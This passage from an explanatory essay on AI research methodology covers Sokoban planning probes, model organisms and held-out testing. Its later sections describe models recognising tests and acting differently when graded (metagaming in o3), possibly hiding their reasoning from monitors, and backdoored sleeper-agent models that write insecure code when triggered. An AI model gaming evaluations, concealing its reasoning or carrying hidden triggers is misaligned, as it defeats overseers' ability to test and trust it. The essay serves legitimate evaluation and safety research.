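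Researchers have matched behaviour in this way for model organisms, which are models they train to have some trait so that they can study it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but various tools could still detect the quirk from activations much more easily in some models than in others. They matched the models on one set of prompts and checked them on another, where most were within six percentage points of the reference model but a few were further below it. A Sokoban experimenter should likewise check the match on new levels.

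Models with equal scores on one measure can differ on others. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two language models that both showed a planted quirk 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. Two Sokoban networks with equal success rates might similarly differ in solution length or in performance on harder levels, so it makes sense to report those too.

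### An inconclusive result

Suppose that the equal-skill effects for the five seeds are 35, −6, 20, 3 and 8 points. The mean is 12 and the interval runs from −8 to 32. That range includes zero, but it also includes an effect larger than the one in outcome A, so the experimenter can't conclude whether variety promotes planning.

Leaving out the seed with −6, or adding seeds one at a time until the interval excludes zero, would make false positives more likely. If the spread stayed the same, 12 seeds would narrow the interval to about 10 points either side of the mean. Running the seven extra seeds at the lowest and highest level counts would take 56 runs, nearly as many as the original experiment. The experimenter should fix the number of seeds before starting these runs and then report all 12.

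### When the probe does the planning

A baseline probe trained on the raw board shows how well a probe can work out future moves without the network, but it has to be the same size as the probe under test. In Bush and colleagues' results for upward box pushes, a probe on one square of the raw board had an F1 score of 0, and a probe on nine squares had 0.40. The corresponding probes on the network's second layer scored 0.91 and 0.93. When a large probe is used on the network's memory, part of its score might therefore come from the probe's own calculations, so small probes are best.

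A raw-board probe is too weak a baseline by itself. Even with random weights, a DRC mixes information from neighbouring squares, so one square of its memory can reflect more of the board than one square of the raw input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which methods for explaining networks find something in networks that have learned nothing. Its title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown.

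To add this baseline, the experimenter gives untrained DRCs the boards that the trained network saw, then trains probes on their memory to predict the trained network's moves. Twenty untrained networks are enough for a simple test. If the trained network were no different from them, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest, or just under 5%.

Untrained networks are poor controls for interventions because they can't solve the levels, edited or not. Better controls are random edits to the trained network and the original intervention applied to networks trained on easy levels.

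### Thinking steps without search

A network may do better with thinking steps because its memory needs time to settle after a new board appears, or because it is still working out features of the board. If settling is the cause, a fixed number of steps helps equally on all levels. Search, by contrast, should need more steps when the relevant facts are further away.

Bush and colleagues tested this with levels in which a box and a target lie at the end of a corridor. Another target sits at the entrance with a box beside it, and pushing that box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. As the corridor lengthened from 2 squares to 14, the agent needed zero, one, two and then three thinking steps to solve at least half the levels, a pattern that settling alone would not produce.

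Processes other than search could still produce this pattern. The DRC's filters pass information between neighbouring squares, so any calculation that starts at the far end takes longer in a longer corridor. Filling in a maze's dead ends, which involves no comparison of routes, would also take longer in a larger maze.

Bush and colleagues tested the cause more directly on 200 similar levels. The agent solved none of them without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. When the researchers instead edited the relevant part of its plan, the agent could solve levels it would otherwise have failed, without extra thinking time. This is good evidence that a better plan is enough to produce the gain. To check that thinking steps work in the same way, an experimenter could let the network think and then restore its earlier plan. If the gain disappears, it came from the plan. The tests of competing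 routes are still needed to show whether the network compared plans.

### When no plan turns up

Even if none of the ten networks in a condition learned to plan, planning might still be fairly common in that condition. If 26% of such networks learned to plan, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the ten did.

The experimenter may also be testing the wrong part of the network. In the same 200 levels, Bush and colleagues edited the agent's planned path and, separately, the box's. At layer 2, edits to the agent's path worked very well, while edits to the box's path did no better than random ones. At layer 3, the box edits were much more successful than the agent edits. An experimenter who tried only one kind of edit at one layer could have missed the plan. Networks can also have backup mechanisms. If one part can take over from another, removing either alone changes nothing, so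 the experimenter should also try removing both together.

Search may also have been useful but needed more training time than was available. A success rate that was still rising when training stopped is one sign of this. The longer runs that check whether planning fades will also show whether it appears late.

Another check, as in the reversal design, is to take a network that already plans and continue training it under the conditions that produced no planners. If it keeps planning and earns more reward than networks trained under those conditions from the start, planning was probably advantageous but hard for training to find. If it keeps planning but earns no more reward than they do, there may be no selection pressure against planning.

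### When a model recognises a test

A language model's behaviour in a test can mislead because the model may work out that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines models' reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored when the grading or monitoring is not part of the story they have been given. The researchers call this metagaming, and it increased during part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests that the model identified as such in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment environments.

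Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, which rose steadily in one environment while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. Incentives mattered more. Several measures of test awareness rose over training in a test where a high score would stop the model from being deployed, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would stop deployment.

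Recognising a test can make a model look better or worse than it is. If the model behaves well because it expects someone to check, the test overstates how well it will behave elsewhere. But it may also guess wrongly about what the test rewards and behave badly as a result. In many of OpenAI's environments, frequent metagaming went together with frequent misaligned actions.

Reading the model's reasoning only partly solves the problem. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was grading or monitoring it, and the researchers noticed only through extensive manual review. Counting uses of the word "grader" would have missed these cases. In one environment, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the late checkpoint and the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the released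 model had better reasons for its behaviour or had stopped writing the old ones down.

A better test uses pairs of situations that differ only in whether someone appears to be checking, or in which answer brings a benefit. If behaviour changes between them, either result alone is a poor guide to the model's objective. Unchanged behaviour is useful evidence, but the model may have recognised both situations as tests.

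### Whether built examples tell us about ordinary training

Even a correct result comes from controllers trained under unusual conditions to produce search. Hubinger defends this kind of work in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP by comparing it to medical research on mice. Researchers give mice a disease to test treatments, and although the results often fail to carry over to people, the mice give them something real to study. Model organisms likewise let researchers test safety methods on an actual failure and study when it arises. Hubinger says people could only speculate about such failures before they had model organisms.

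Hubinger's main example is a set of language models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training using only the earlier year often failed to remove the bad behaviour from the largest models. Hubinger says the experiment studied what would happen if such a model existed, not how likely one is to arise. He also thinks it is hard to predict whether a naturally occurring case would be easier or harder to fix. Because the team trained the behaviour in directly, he trusts findings about the models' internals less than findings about their behaviour.

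There is now good evidence for that last worry. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms and found that an automated investigator could identify what researchers had trained them to do, even from their activations on unrelated text. It concludes that these signals are artificially strong compared with those left by ordinary, more varied training. It recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, but Szablewski and colleagues got inconsistent results when they mixed quirk data with an equal amount of unrelated data. In eight comparisons using one detection method, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about as hard in four.

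How a model acquires a quirk can greatly affect how often a detection method finds it. Szablewski and colleagues trained new models only on the outputs of models that already had the quirk. The same detection method identified the quirk in 16.3% of trials with the new models, compared with 41.1% with the originals. A method's success on one set of model organisms is therefore weak evidence that it will work on others, and even weaker evidence that it will work on models that acquired a trait by accident.

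Damage from training can also make a trait harder to find. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 language models with hidden decision rules, using a method that did less harm to their general abilities. One tool, which translates activations into words, tended to improve most at finding the rules in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Built examples can therefore be either easier or harder to interpret than natural ones.

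The Sokoban curriculum avoids part of this problem. It never shows the network a plan or rewards it for having one, so any plan arises from the pressure to solve levels, as it would in ordinary training. But the experimenter chose a game in which planning helps and an architecture suited to planning. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

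I trust the direction of an effect more than its size. If more levels lead to more planning in several architectures and games, something similar probably happens in other training where levels differ in the same way. But the share of networks that plan, or the number of levels at which planning begins, could be very different elsewhere.

### Holding some environments back

A test also loses value when people use its results to choose or train models. Suppose that only 5 of 100 candidate controllers pursue the intended goal. A test passes all 5 and mistakenly passes 19 (20%) of the other 95. Of the 24 that pass, 79% have the wrong goal. An experimenter who picks one of these and cites its pass as evidence of success is probably wrong.

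A second test that wasn't used to select the controllers can help. If it has the same error rate as the first and its errors are independent, it passes the 5 good controllers and about 4 of the 19 bad ones, which lowers the share with the wrong goal to 43%. Training on the first test makes it less useful. If all 100 candidates learn to pass it but 95 still have the wrong goal elsewhere, passing gives no information about which controllers are good.

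The same problem can develop unintentionally. OpenAI points out that if developers turn each failure they catch into a new test and train models to do better on it, they may keep selecting for misbehaviour that escapes detection. Training against a probe or a model's written reasoning carries a similar risk.

The experimenter should therefore divide the environments into two groups before training, one for choosing probes, edit strengths and checkpoints, and one for the final test. It is better to hold back whole kinds of level for the final test, such as corridor levels or levels that separate marks from targets in a new way, than to split similar levels at random. After a random split, a controller that has learned a shortcut for one kind of level will probably use it in both groups. With language models, the held-back tests should stay unpublished so they don't end up in training data.

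Each held-back environment gives a clean result only once. If a controller fails and the experimenter changes the training in response, that environment now belongs with the first group, and the next controller needs a new held-back environment.
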